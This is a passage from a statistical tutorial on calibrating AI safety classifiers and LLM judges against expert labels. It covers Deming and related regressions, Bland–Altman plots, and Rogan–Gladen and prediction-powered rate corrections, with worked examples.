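With the observed variances of 125 and 50 and the covariance of 60, *D* is 50 − 0.56 × 125 = −20. The square root is √(400 + 8,064) = 92, so the slope is (−20 + 92)/120 = 0.6. The line passes through the two averages, so the intercept is 34 − 0.6 × 40 = 10. Both the slope and the intercept are correct. With 400 responses and the right δ, a 95% interval for the slope would run from about 0.55 to 0.65.

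### Why the paired scores cannot supply δ

If the true scores and the errors are all normally distributed, δ cannot be estimated from the same 400 pairs of scores. Each row of the table below describes a different laboratory, but all three would observe variances of 125 and 50 and a covariance of 60.

| True slope | Variance of true scores | Experts' error variance | Classifier's error variance | δ |
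|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 120 | 5 | 20 | 4.00 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 25 | 14 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 45 | 5 | 0.11 |

Gillard (2010), in *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*, explains that the model has more unknowns than the data can determine. The six unknowns are the mean and variance of the true scores, the intercept, the slope and the two error variances. The data provide only five quantities, which are two means, two variances and a covariance. When the two measures are jointly normal, these five quantities describe their distribution completely, so a larger sample or a better method can't provide a sixth.

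Scores that are not normally distributed contain more information about the slope. If a few responses are far more harmful than the rest, the true scores are skewed, and the skewness can identify the slope without δ. One way to estimate the slope is to multiply the deviation of each response's expert score from the expert average by the square of its classifier score's deviation from the classifier average, average the products, and divide by the same average with the two measures swapped. Gillard cites a simulation in which a refined version of this method worked well with 50 observations and badly with 25. The method also requires errors that are unrelated to the true score. Near the end of a bounded scale the errors are skewed, so a laboratory would have trouble distinguishing their skewness from that of the true scores.

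Another method is to compare groups. Abraham Wald proposed splitting the data into a high half and a low half and dividing the difference in average *Y* by the difference in average *X*. Splitting at the median expert score doesn't help, because responses that the expert scored too high are more likely to land in the high half. If the scores are normally distributed, the slope is again 0.48. But if the laboratory can separate the responses into two groups without using any score, the errors average out within each group. For example, if responses from a model with its safety training removed average 20 points higher on the expert scale and 12 points higher on the classifier's than those from the other group, the slope is 12/20, or 0.6.

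This only works if the classifier scores both groups in the same way. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had a language-model judge and one human rate 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable code, and a version that a language model had tidied up. The judge ranked the programs much as the human did, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap between its ratings of the tidied and raw versions was 2.8 times the human's gap of 1.25 points. Random errors in individual ratings would mostly cancel out in such a gap. But nearly all the disagreement was about the raw versions, so the judge may rate raw output unusually low rather than use a wider scale throughout. The paper points out that the human's ratings of the raw versions could also be the wrong ones.

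### Orthogonal regression and total least squares

*Orthogonal regression* sets δ to 1. It minimises the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line, which biologists call the major axis. Robert Adcock proposed it in the 1870s. Charles Kummell soon extended it to other values of δ, arguing that experienced practitioners generally know enough about their errors to agree on a value. W. Edwards Deming later included the method in a book, and it is now known as Deming regression. Kummell's argument is hard to apply to a new language-model judge, because no one has had much experience with its errors.

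In the main example, orthogonal regression gives a slope of 0.554. This is better than the 0.48 from ordinary least squares but still too shallow, because in these units the classifier has less error variance than the experts.

The orthogonal slope depends heavily on the units, even when the responses, the experts and the classifier stay the same. If the laboratory records the classifier's scores from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the slope, converted back to the old units, is 0.480, the same as with ordinary least squares. If it instead records only the expert scores from 0 to 1, the slope is 0.833. When a measure's scale is shrunk, even large errors in it add little to the squared distances, so the fit attributes nearly all the scatter to that measure.

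Gillard notes that this objection disappears if δ changes with the units. Dividing the classifier's scores by 100 divides δ by 10,000, from 0.56 to 0.000056, and Deming regression then gives 0.6 as before. Choosing δ = 1 because it looks neutral is therefore a mistake unless there is reason to think the two error variances are equal in the units used. There might be such a reason when, for instance, the laboratory compares two panels of similar experts who use the same form.

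*Total least squares* extends orthogonal regression to several predictors. A laboratory might want to relate the classifier's score to separate expert scores for how dangerous a response is and how easy it would be to follow. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each response and a column for each measure, and subtract each column's average.
2. Apply a *singular value decomposition*, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and the spread of the data along each one.
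3. Take the direction with the least spread. The fitted plane is perpendicular to it, so the slope for each predictor is minus that predictor's entry divided by the classifier's entry.

With only one predictor, the direction of least spread in the main example is (0.485, −0.875), and the slope is 0.485/0.875, or 0.554 again.

Total least squares also depends on the units of every column. If the laboratory knows the error variances, it can divide each column by the standard deviation of its error before fitting, then convert the slopes back to the original units. With one predictor, this is Deming regression. The basic method also assumes that every column contains error, so it's unsuitable for an error-free predictor, such as an indicator of which chatbot wrote the response. Gillard mentions extensions for correlated errors and for errors whose distribution varies between entries.

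### The geometric-mean line

Some researchers avoid choosing δ by taking the geometric mean of the two ordinary regression slopes. Those slopes are 0.48 and 0.833, so the *geometric-mean line* has a slope of √(0.48 × 0.833), or 0.632. This slope also equals the classifier's standard deviation divided by the experts'. Changing the units or swapping the two measures doesn't affect the line.

Geometric-mean regression still assumes a value of δ. It is Deming regression with δ = Var(*Y*)/Var(*X*), here 0.4, which is correct only when both measures are equally reliable. In the example, the experts' reliability is 0.80 and the classifier's is 0.72, so the line is a little too steep. If the classifier's error variance rose from 14 to above 28.8, the geometric-mean slope would be further from the true slope than the uncorrected slope is.

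A more serious weakness is that the size of the slope does not depend on the covariance. Fontanari and Santos examine the case where the two quantities are unrelated. A classifier whose scores were unrelated to harm and had a variance of 50 would still get a slope of about 0.63, with its sign decided by chance. Fisheries scientists have argued for decades over whether to use this line. Gillard describes how William Ricker promoted it and how critics objected that error variances only contaminate the data and so shouldn't determine the slope. A laboratory that uses this line should at least report the correlation as well.

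### Equation error

So far, the classifier's error *v* has covered every reason why its score might depart from the line. In practice there are two kinds of departure. The classifier may give the same response different scores on different runs, which is measurement error. It may also score a villain's speech too high because the words are alarming, and do so on every run. The second kind is *equation error*, a departure that would remain if both measures were free of noise. Writing it as *q*, the model becomes

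*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *q* + *v*.

Raymond Carroll and David Ruppert warned in *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models* (1996) that analysts often forget *q* when they choose δ. They then usually correct too much and get a slope that is too steep.

Suppose that only 6 of the classifier's 14 units of error variance show up when the laboratory reruns it, and that the other 8 are equation error. The laboratory divides the 6 by the experts' 25 and sets δ to 0.24. Then *D* is 50 − 30 = 20, the square root is √(400 + 3,456) = 62.1, and the slope is 82.1/120, or 0.684. But δ must include all of the classifier's scatter around the line, which makes it (6 + 8)/25 = 0.56. By leaving out the 8 units, the laboratory attributes to the experts scatter that comes from the classifier.

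The extreme case is a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same text the same score. Reruns show no variation, so the estimate of δ is 0 and the slope is 0.833. The fit then treats all of the scatter as expert error. This is equivalent to regressing expert on classifier and inverting the slope, which gave the upper end of the bracket in the previous section.

Many automated judges come close to this. When Tiwari reran Llama-3-8B, its three scores for an answer had an average standard deviation of only 0.28 points, but its scores differed from the human average by 27.7 points on average. An analyst who set δ from the reruns would leave out almost all of the judge's error.

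The table lists the slopes that the different choices give for the same data.

| Method | δ it assumes | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, classifier on expert | infinite | 0.480 |
| Orthogonal regression | 1 | 0.554 |
| Deming regression with the right δ | 0.56 | 0.600 |
| Geometric-mean line | 0.40 | 0.632 |
| Deming regression with δ from reruns | 0.24 | 0.684 |
| Deming regression with a deterministic classifier | 0 | 0.833 |

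The reliability correction from the previous section avoids this problem. Dividing 0.48 by the experts' reliability of 0.80 gives 0.6 no matter how the classifier's 14 units are split between *q* and *v*, because the correction uses only the experts' error. Fontanari and Santos make the same point about noise in the outcome generally. The correction still works only if *q* is unrelated to the true score and to the experts' errors. If the villain's speech also misleads the experts, both methods will give the wrong slope.

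Equation error also makes "the true slope" ambiguous. In a review of line fitting for biologists, Warton and colleagues (2006) stress that measurement error and equation error have quite different implications for the choice of method. Astronomers call equation error intrinsic scatter, and *Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter* argues that when it is present there is no single true slope, only a true slope for each way of drawing the line. In the main example, suppose someone removed all the random noise and left the 8 units of *q*. The average classifier score would rise by 0.6 for each point of true harmfulness, but regressing true harmfulness on the classifier's score and inverting the slope would give 0.733. The laboratory wants 0.6 for reporting the average scores of new chatbots, and it has to assume that *q* averages zero for each chatbot.

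### Fitting the line in practice

The laboratory should plot the scores before fitting anything. The plot can show whether a straight line is reasonable, whether scores cluster at the ends of a scale, and whether a few responses lie far from the rest.

Next, the laboratory needs repeated measurements. Two experts should independently label each response in a random subset, say 100 of the 400. Rerunning the classifier is cheap but misses equation error, so the laboratory should also have it score reworded responses, which will reveal some of that error. If rewording revealed 5 of the 8 hidden units, δ would rise from 0.24 to 0.44 and the slope would fall from 0.684 to 0.623.

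The laboratory can also estimate how much equation error the reruns don't capture. The corrected slope of 0.6 implies that the classifier's total error variance is Var(*Y*) − 0.6 × Cov(*X*, *Y*) = 50 − 36 = 14. Reruns account for 6, which leaves 8 as equation error. If the implied total were smaller than the variance between reruns, the likely explanations would be that the experts' reliability had been underestimated or that the experts and the classifier share errors. For example, an expert reliability of 0.60 would give a corrected slope of 0.8 and an implied total of only 2.

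With that total, δ is 0.56 and Deming regression gives a slope of 0.6, which the laboratory already knew from the correction. A laboratory with good double labels therefore has little need for Deming regression to find the slope. The method is more useful when nobody has repeated the expert labels but there is some basis for a range of δ.

A *bootstrap over items* is the usual way to estimate the slope's uncertainty. The laboratory draws 400 responses at random from its 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the scores for a response together, including repeat scores, and estimates δ and the slope again. It does this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the slopes as the interval. If the calibration set was stratified, the laboratory should redraw within each stratum and keep the weights.

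The bootstrap should also keep responses to the same prompt together. Tiwari used 5,000 bootstrap samples and got a 95% interval of 0.145 to 0.405 for the correlation between Llama-3-8B and the human ratings. The 300 responses came from 100 prompts, three per prompt, but the bootstrap resampled individual responses rather than whole prompts. If responses to the same prompt tend to have similar errors, the interval is too narrow.

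*Robust estimation of carbon dioxide airborne fraction under measurement errors* (2024) lists the lack of standard error formulas as a drawback of Deming regression. Gillard does describe large-sample approximations, but one simulation study found that they need about 50 observations. *Consistency and Efficiency of Ordinary Least Squares, Maximum Likelihood*, which compares several such methods, also found that maximum-likelihood estimates were unreliable in small samples and stabilized in larger ones.

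An interval calculated with δ fixed leaves out the uncertainty about δ. With 100 double-labelled responses, the experts' error variance of 25 has a standard error of about 3.5. Even if the laboratory knew the classifier's total error exactly, δ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.78, giving slopes from 0.62 down to 0.57. *A machine learning pipeline to classify foetal heart rate deceleration* used Deming regression to compare an automated method with clinicians' labels, because both contained error, and obtained a slope of 1.108 with a 95% interval of 1.025 to 1.191. To judge whether the real slope differs from 1, a reader also needs to know how far a different δ would move that interval.

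The last step is therefore to vary δ and publish the results. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults* had no repeated measurements, so it fitted Deming regressions at ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and presented them only as a test of assumptions. In the main example, those values of δ would give slopes of 0.68, 0.61, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50. All five are well below 1, so the claim that the classifier compresses the experts' scale would hold across this range. A laboratory whose conclusion holds at every value tested doesn't need to know δ precisely.

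### Crowded scores, uneven noise and outliers

Safety scores often cluster at one end of the scale because most responses are plainly harmless. The true scores in that cluster hardly differ, so the differences between measured scores are mostly noise. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) compared how people and language models scored whether two database entries describe the same thing. The human scores for matching pairs averaged 9.8 and varied little. With one type of prompt, the rank correlations between model and human scores were only 0.23 to 0.41 for these pairs, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for non-matching pairs. The paper initially proposes bias in the judges as a possible explanation, but acknowledges that the lack of variation alone would lower the correlation.

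A pile-up of scores at the limits of the scale also breaks the model's assumptions. If a response's true score is 98 out of 100, an expert can't score it more than 2 points too high but can easily score it 10 points too low, so the errors depend on the true score and don't average zero. The laboratory can fit the line with and without the responses at the limits, though leaving them out selects responses by their noisy scores, which can also bias the slope. If the two fits differ much, a straight line is probably the wrong summary. These methods don't apply to yes-or-no labels, because every score is then at a limit.

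A compressed plot can have other causes. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's ratings of how biased an answer was rose with the judge's ratings but covered a narrower range. People may have avoided the ends of the scale. But the researchers plotted the average human score at each judge score, which amounts to regressing human scores on judge scores, so noise in the judge's scores would also compress the plot.

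Error variance can also change along the scale. Douglas Hawkins notes in *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison* (2025) that it is rarely constant in clinical chemistry. *Weighted Deming regression* gives less weight to items with noisier scores. Some versions assume that errors grow in proportion to the amount measured, as they do in many chemical assays. That assumption is unlikely to suit a scale from 0 to 100, where experts often agree about the extremes and disagree in the middle. The plot of repeated scores described in the previous section shows which pattern the data follow.

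The noise may also differ between responses because different numbers of experts scored them. If five experts scored some responses and one expert scored the rest, the error variance is 5 for the five-expert averages and 25 for the single scores. *A Novel Two-stage Deming Regression Framework with Applications to Association Analysis* (2024) describes a generalised form of Deming regression for error variances that vary but are known for each observation.

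Outliers have a large influence because every method described so far squares the distances. Suppose somebody enters an expert score of 0 and a classifier score of 100 for one of the 400 responses. That response moves the Deming slope from 0.60 to 0.65 and the ordinary slope from 0.48 to 0.41. The laboratory should check such responses before fitting the line. Some will have mistyped scores, and others will reveal a kind of content that the classifier or the experts misjudge.

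*Passing–Bablok regression* is less sensitive to outliers. It calculates the slope of the line through each pair of responses (79,800 slopes for 400 responses) and takes a median. The median is shifted to allow for the number of slopes below −1, so that swapping the two measures gives the same line. *Robust Regression Techniques for Multiple Method Comparison and Transformation* notes that reviews and guidelines recommend it when there are outliers or when the relationship bends near the ends of the range.

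Papers differ on what the method assumes. *Dried blood spot versus venous blood sampling for phenylalanine and tyrosine* says the method makes no assumptions about how the samples and errors are distributed. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* says it assumes a linear relationship, errors with the same distribution in both measures, and a constant ratio of error variances. *A novel software for method comparison* adds that the relationship should be strong and positive.

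The longer list is safer to follow. The method treats both measures alike, so it cannot allow for one being noisier. Its cut-off at −1 also suits measures on similar scales. With normal scores, it would give a slope of 0.595 in the main example, which is close to the true slope by luck. If the classifier's scores were recorded from 0 to 1, the slope would be 0.482 after converting back to the original units. The method also works badly on a scale from 1 to 5, where many pairs of responses have the same score on one or both measures.

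### Bland–Altman plots

When both measures use the same scale, the laboratory can also look at how far apart the two scores are. A *Bland–Altman plot* has a point for each response, with the average of the two scores on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. The average difference is the *bias*. The *limits of agreement* are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of the points should fall between them if the differences follow a bell curve.

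In the main example, the classifier's scores average 6 points below the experts'. The variance of the difference is 125 + 50 − 2 × 60 = 55, so its standard deviation is 7.4 and the limits run from −20.5 to 8.5.

The classifier's bias varies with the true score, which the single figure of −6 does not show. In the study of blood samples, the intercept of the fitted line represents *constant bias*, which is the same at every level, and the slope represents *proportional bias*, which changes with the level. With an intercept of 10 and a slope of 0.6, the classifier on average scores a completely harmless response 10 points too high, matches the true score at 25, and falls 30 points below it at 100. On the plot, the points slope downwards from left to right.

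Unequal noise can also produce a trend on the plot, so a trend does not prove proportional bias. The perfect classifier from the previous section would show a downward trend against these experts because an expert score that is too high raises the average and lowers the difference. It would appear about 7 points more lenient at an average score of 80 than at 20. The laboratory can use the plot to spot a pattern but needs the corrected slope to measure it.

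The limits include the experts' noise as well as the classifier's, so they should be compared with the limits between two experts. For two equally strict experts, these would be about ±13.9 points. If the true line were used to convert the classifier's scores to the expert scale, the limits between classifier and expert would be ±15.7, so the classifier would differ from an expert only slightly more than a second expert would. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* made this kind of comparison and found that the differences between two people were similar to those between a person and the judge.

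The limits are calculated from the points themselves, so finding nearly all the points inside them shows very little. *System design for monitoring REDOX potential in treated water* compared a new sensor with a commercial one and found a bias of −17.6 millivolts and a standard deviation of 5.1. All the points fell within the limits, and the paper presents this as a sign of consistent performance. The small standard deviation is better evidence of consistency. Whether a 10-millivolt error matters depends on how the sensor is used.

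A report of bias also needs to state which score was subtracted from which. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compared relevance scores that a language model and people gave to search results. It gives the bias as 0.28 in one sentence but calls it negative in another, and gives limits of −2.1 and 1.62. The midpoint of those limits is −0.24, so the bias was probably negative, with the model's score subtracted from the human score. That would fit the paper's statement that the model was slightly more generous.

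Limits for averages do not apply to single outputs. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) plotted GPT-4o against human judges, with each point combining the scores of all the documents for one search query. The bias was larger and the limits wider for queries close in meaning to many others than for isolated ones. Combining scores cancels some of the random error, so the limits for a single document would normally be wider than those on the plot.

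## Correcting a yes-or-no classifier's rate with expert labels

Most safety evaluations report a rate, such as the share of responses that a classifier flagged as harmful. In the running example, the classifier flags 12.5% of the 10,000 responses, but only 10% are truly harmful. The laboratory wants to use its 400 expert labels to estimate the true rate from the classifier's rate. For now, assume again that the experts never err, so a reference label always equals the true state.

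### Why the corrections for scores do not carry over

Write *Z* = 1 for a truly harmful response and *Z* = 0 for a harmless one, and let *C* be the classifier's label, coded the same way. The classifier's error, *C* − *Z*, depends on the true state, since the label for a response in either state can be wrong in only one direction. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the error averages −0.20 among harmful responses and +0.05 among harmless ones. Writing θ for the true rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity,

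Cov(*C* − *Z*, *Z*) = θ(1 − θ)(Se + Sp − 2).

This is −0.0225 in the example. It is zero only if the classifier is perfect or every response has the same true state.

The reliability ratio and Deming regression both assume that error adds to the variance of the true scores. Here the true labels have a variance of 0.090 and the errors a variance of 0.064, so under that assumption the classifier's labels would have a variance of 0.154. Their actual variance is 0.109 because the errors are negatively correlated with the true labels. Corrections for yes-or-no labels therefore use sensitivity and specificity instead.

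### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. The flagged responses consist of harmful ones that the classifier caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, so the flagged rate *p* is

*p* = θ Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

θ = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075/0.75, or 10%. The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that is equally likely to flag harmful and harmless responses, in which case the flagged rate contains no information about the true rate.

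Lee and colleagues show that false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate of harm is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 20% for this classifier. The uncorrected rate is too high when harm is rarer than that and too low when it is more common.

The laboratory has to estimate *p*, Se and Sp, and each adds uncertainty. Suppose it has *n* responses with only a classifier result, and a calibration set with *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless responses. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

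[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Running the classifier on more responses shrinks only the first term. With 400 randomly chosen labels and 9,600 other responses, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, and two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this variance, after adding one correct and one wrong verdict to each calibration count to improve the interval in small samples. They tested it on simulated data for a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 200 calibration labels and 1,000 other outputs. Their 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except when the true rate was near the value at which false positives and false negatives cancel.

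### A published comparison of 500 outputs

*SARSteer*, a paper on steering audio-language models to refuse harmful requests, includes a comparison of classifier and reference labels for 500 outputs.

| | Reference: harmful | Reference: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: harmful | 183 | 43 |
| Classifier: harmless | 3 | 271 |

The sensitivity is 183/186, or 0.984, and the specificity is 271/314, or 0.863. Suppose a laboratory used these figures to correct the classifier's flagged rate on 10,000 new outputs.

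| Flagged rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37.0% | 33.8% to 40.1% |
| 15% | 1.5% | −3.0% to 6.0% |
| 13% | −0.8% | −5.4% to 3.8% |

The classifier wrongly flags 13.7% of harmless outputs. It flagged 15% of the new outputs, which is barely higher, so the data are compatible with none of them being harmful. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 314 harmless outputs in the calibration set. The laboratory would need about 3,600 to exclude zero at an estimate of 1.5%. Experts could rule out a rate of zero with far less labeling by reading about 250 randomly chosen new outputs, in which they would expect to find about four harmful ones.

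The estimate for a flagged rate of 13% is negative because the classifier flagged fewer outputs than we would expect if all of them were harmless. This could be chance, since the interval includes positive rates. A flagged rate of 5% would be much harder to explain by chance, and would suggest that the classifier's specificity is higher on the new outputs than on the old ones. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, but a laboratory that averages over many models should average the original values, since replacing the negative ones with zero raises the average.

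The 500 outputs were a stratified sample, so these error rates may not describe the classifier's performance in general. If the strata depended on the classifier's verdict and were sampled at different rates, the raw counts need the sampling weights described earlier. If the strata were different datasets or attacks, 0.863 is an average over their mix in the sample, and new outputs may have a different mix.

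### Dividing calibration labels between harmful and harmless outputs

The variance formula also shows how many harmful and harmless outputs a calibration set should contain. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of roughly

*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)],

with Se and Sp estimated from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. In the running example the ratio is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, so a calibration set of 400 would contain 311 harmless and 89 harmful responses.

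This would lower the standard error only from 1.68 points to 1.65, because a random sample already contains roughly 360 harmless and 40 harmful responses. An even split would raise it to 1.94. Choi and colleagues also point out that nobody knows which outputs are harmful before the experts read them. The experts would have to read about 890 randomly sampled responses to find 89 harmful ones. Taking them from the flagged responses would be quicker but would introduce verification bias. The rule is more useful to a laboratory that already has labelled responses from the same kind of material.

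### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the flagged rate on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the classifier overstates harm in the calibration set:

PPI estimate = *p* − (flagged rate in the calibration set − harmful rate in the calibration set).

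If the classifier flagged 12.5% of the calibration set and the experts called 10% harmful, the laboratory would subtract 2.5 percentage points from the flagged rate on the other responses. If the calibration set is a random sample of the same material, the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the classifier is.

A bad classifier can make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone, though. *PPI++* avoids this in large samples by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the classifier:

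PPI++ estimate = harmful rate in the calibration set + λ(*p* − flagged rate in the calibration set).

Setting λ to 0 uses only the expert labels, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. With *m* expert labels, the most precise choice is

λ = Cov(*Z*, *C*) / [(1 + *m*/*n*) Var(*C*)],

which is 0.59 in the running example. The laboratory has to estimate λ from its labels, and Choi and colleagues cite work showing that this can add substantial uncertainty when there are few of them.

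Rogan–Gladen fits the same formula with λ = 1/*J*, or 1.33 here. The methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the flagged rate on the large set differs from that in the calibration set. If the two flagged rates are equal, every method returns the share of responses that the experts labeled harmful.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive an estimator with the smallest possible variance in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, it weights the flagged and unflagged groups as the Begg and Greenes correction does. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best λ and a joint maximum-likelihood fit of the true rate, sensitivity and specificity both match the estimator's precision in large samples.

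### How precise the methods are

Chen and colleagues also prove that PPI's large-sample variance is never greater than Rogan–Gladen's, and that the two are equal only for a perfect classifier. The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for the running example's classifier when 400 randomly chosen responses have expert labels and 9,600 others do not.

| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 10% | True rate 50% |
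|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.70 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.52 | 1.68 | 2.25 |
| PPI | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.80 |
| PPI++ | 0.64 | 1.12 | 1.67 |

When 2% of responses are harmful, a laboratory that applied Rogan–Gladen would more than double the error it would have had by ignoring the classifier. PPI also does worse than the expert labels alone, and PPI++ improves on them only slightly. (The figures for 2% are rough, since 400 random labels would include only about eight harmful responses.)

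Chen and colleagues' simulations show the same order. They used 2,000 items, 1% to 10% of which had human labels, and judges with sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%. When both were 60%, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three pairs of models, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes for calibration. With Rogan–Gladen, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which leaves most win rates possible. The intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++.

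Even the PPI++ result is weaker than it looks, because the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula. The judges' *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information. The experiment is good evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with weak judges, but it does not show that weak judges reduce the number of human labels needed.

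### Reusing a calibration set on new material

Laboratories often want to label one calibration set and use it for every later model. Suppose the calibration set in the running example came from an old chatbot, with 10% of responses harmful and 12.5% flagged, and the laboratory uses it to correct a new chatbot's flagged rate.

| What is different about the new chatbot | True rate | Flagged rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
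|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| True rate is 2% | 2% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Specificity is 90%, not 95% | 10% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity is 60%, not 80% | 10% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.0% | 8.8% |

If only the true rate changes between the calibration and test data, Rogan–Gladen is the only one of these methods that remains correct. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for using it. In their simulation, 50% of the test outputs were in the positive class, and the share in the calibration data ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed.

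If the classifier's error rates change instead, Rogan–Gladen is the worst of the three. PPI++ looks best in the last two rows because its estimate stays closest to the old chatbot's rate, which happens to be the correct rate in those rows. In the second row, staying close to the old rate makes PPI++ the worst.

The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal. With the 500 outputs from *SARSteer* and a new flagged rate of 15%, Rogan–Gladen gives 1.5% and PPI gives 7%. The laboratory can't tell from the flagged rate which estimate is closer to the truth. If it labels a fresh random sample of the new chatbot's responses, it avoids this problem and can choose PPI++ for its precision.

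Lee and colleagues justify the assumption of constant error rates by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and the same prompt on both sets. That is not enough if the judge reacts to style, as the earlier experiment with added apologies showed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when two models share a calibration set but the judge is better at assessing one of them. Let *J* and *f* be the Youden index and the false-alarm rate in the calibration set, and *J*′ and *f*′ the same quantities for the new model. The error in the Rogan–Gladen estimate is then

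[θ(*J*′ − *J*) + (*f*′ − *f*)] / *J*.

In the table's third row, the numerator is 0.045, and dividing it by a *J* of 0.75 gives the error of 6 percentage points. With a *J* of 0.30, the same mismatch would give an error of 15 percentage points, and more labels of the old kind would not reduce it.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Two judge models marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives estimates of this difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

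| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Correcting with a shared calibration set increased the error and still ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence. PPI++ ranked the right model ahead but overestimated its lead. Mistral Large had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

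Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. On biology, the laboratory would have had a warning from these figures, because the interval for the difference in *J* was far from zero. The figures were less helpful on the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate. The interval for the difference included zero for both judges, but Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. An interval that includes zero may only mean that there are too few labels to detect a difference.

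With this check, sharing also saves much less labeling, because the laboratory has to label some responses from every model to find out whether sharing is justified. Sharing makes more sense once a laboratory has found that the judge's error rates are stable across several similar models.

### How many expert labels the classifier saves

Lee and colleagues give an example in which a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has scored an unlimited number of outputs and flagged 30% of them. They say about 200 calibration labels, half from each class, are enough for a 95% interval shorter than 0.1.

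The interval in that example is unusually narrow, because the corrected rate is exactly zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. With 200 labels, the paper's formula still gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13, and about 360 labels are needed to bring the width below 0.1. If the judge flagged 60% of outputs, making the corrected rate 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 0.18 wide. Using 200 random expert labels without the judge would give a width of 0.14.

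Lee and colleagues also calculate when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of expert labels alone. For a classifier with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85% when half of all outputs are harmful, 93% when a tenth are, and 98% when 2% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

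A better estimator saves more, but there is a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that no unbiased method can make a random sample of expert labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its size, where ρ is the correlation between the classifier's labels and the true ones. This holds however many outputs the classifier scores. For the running example's classifier, the limit is 1.22 at a true rate of 2%, 1.86 at 10% and 2.36 at 50%. At a true rate of 10%, then, 400 expert labels could do the work of at most 745.

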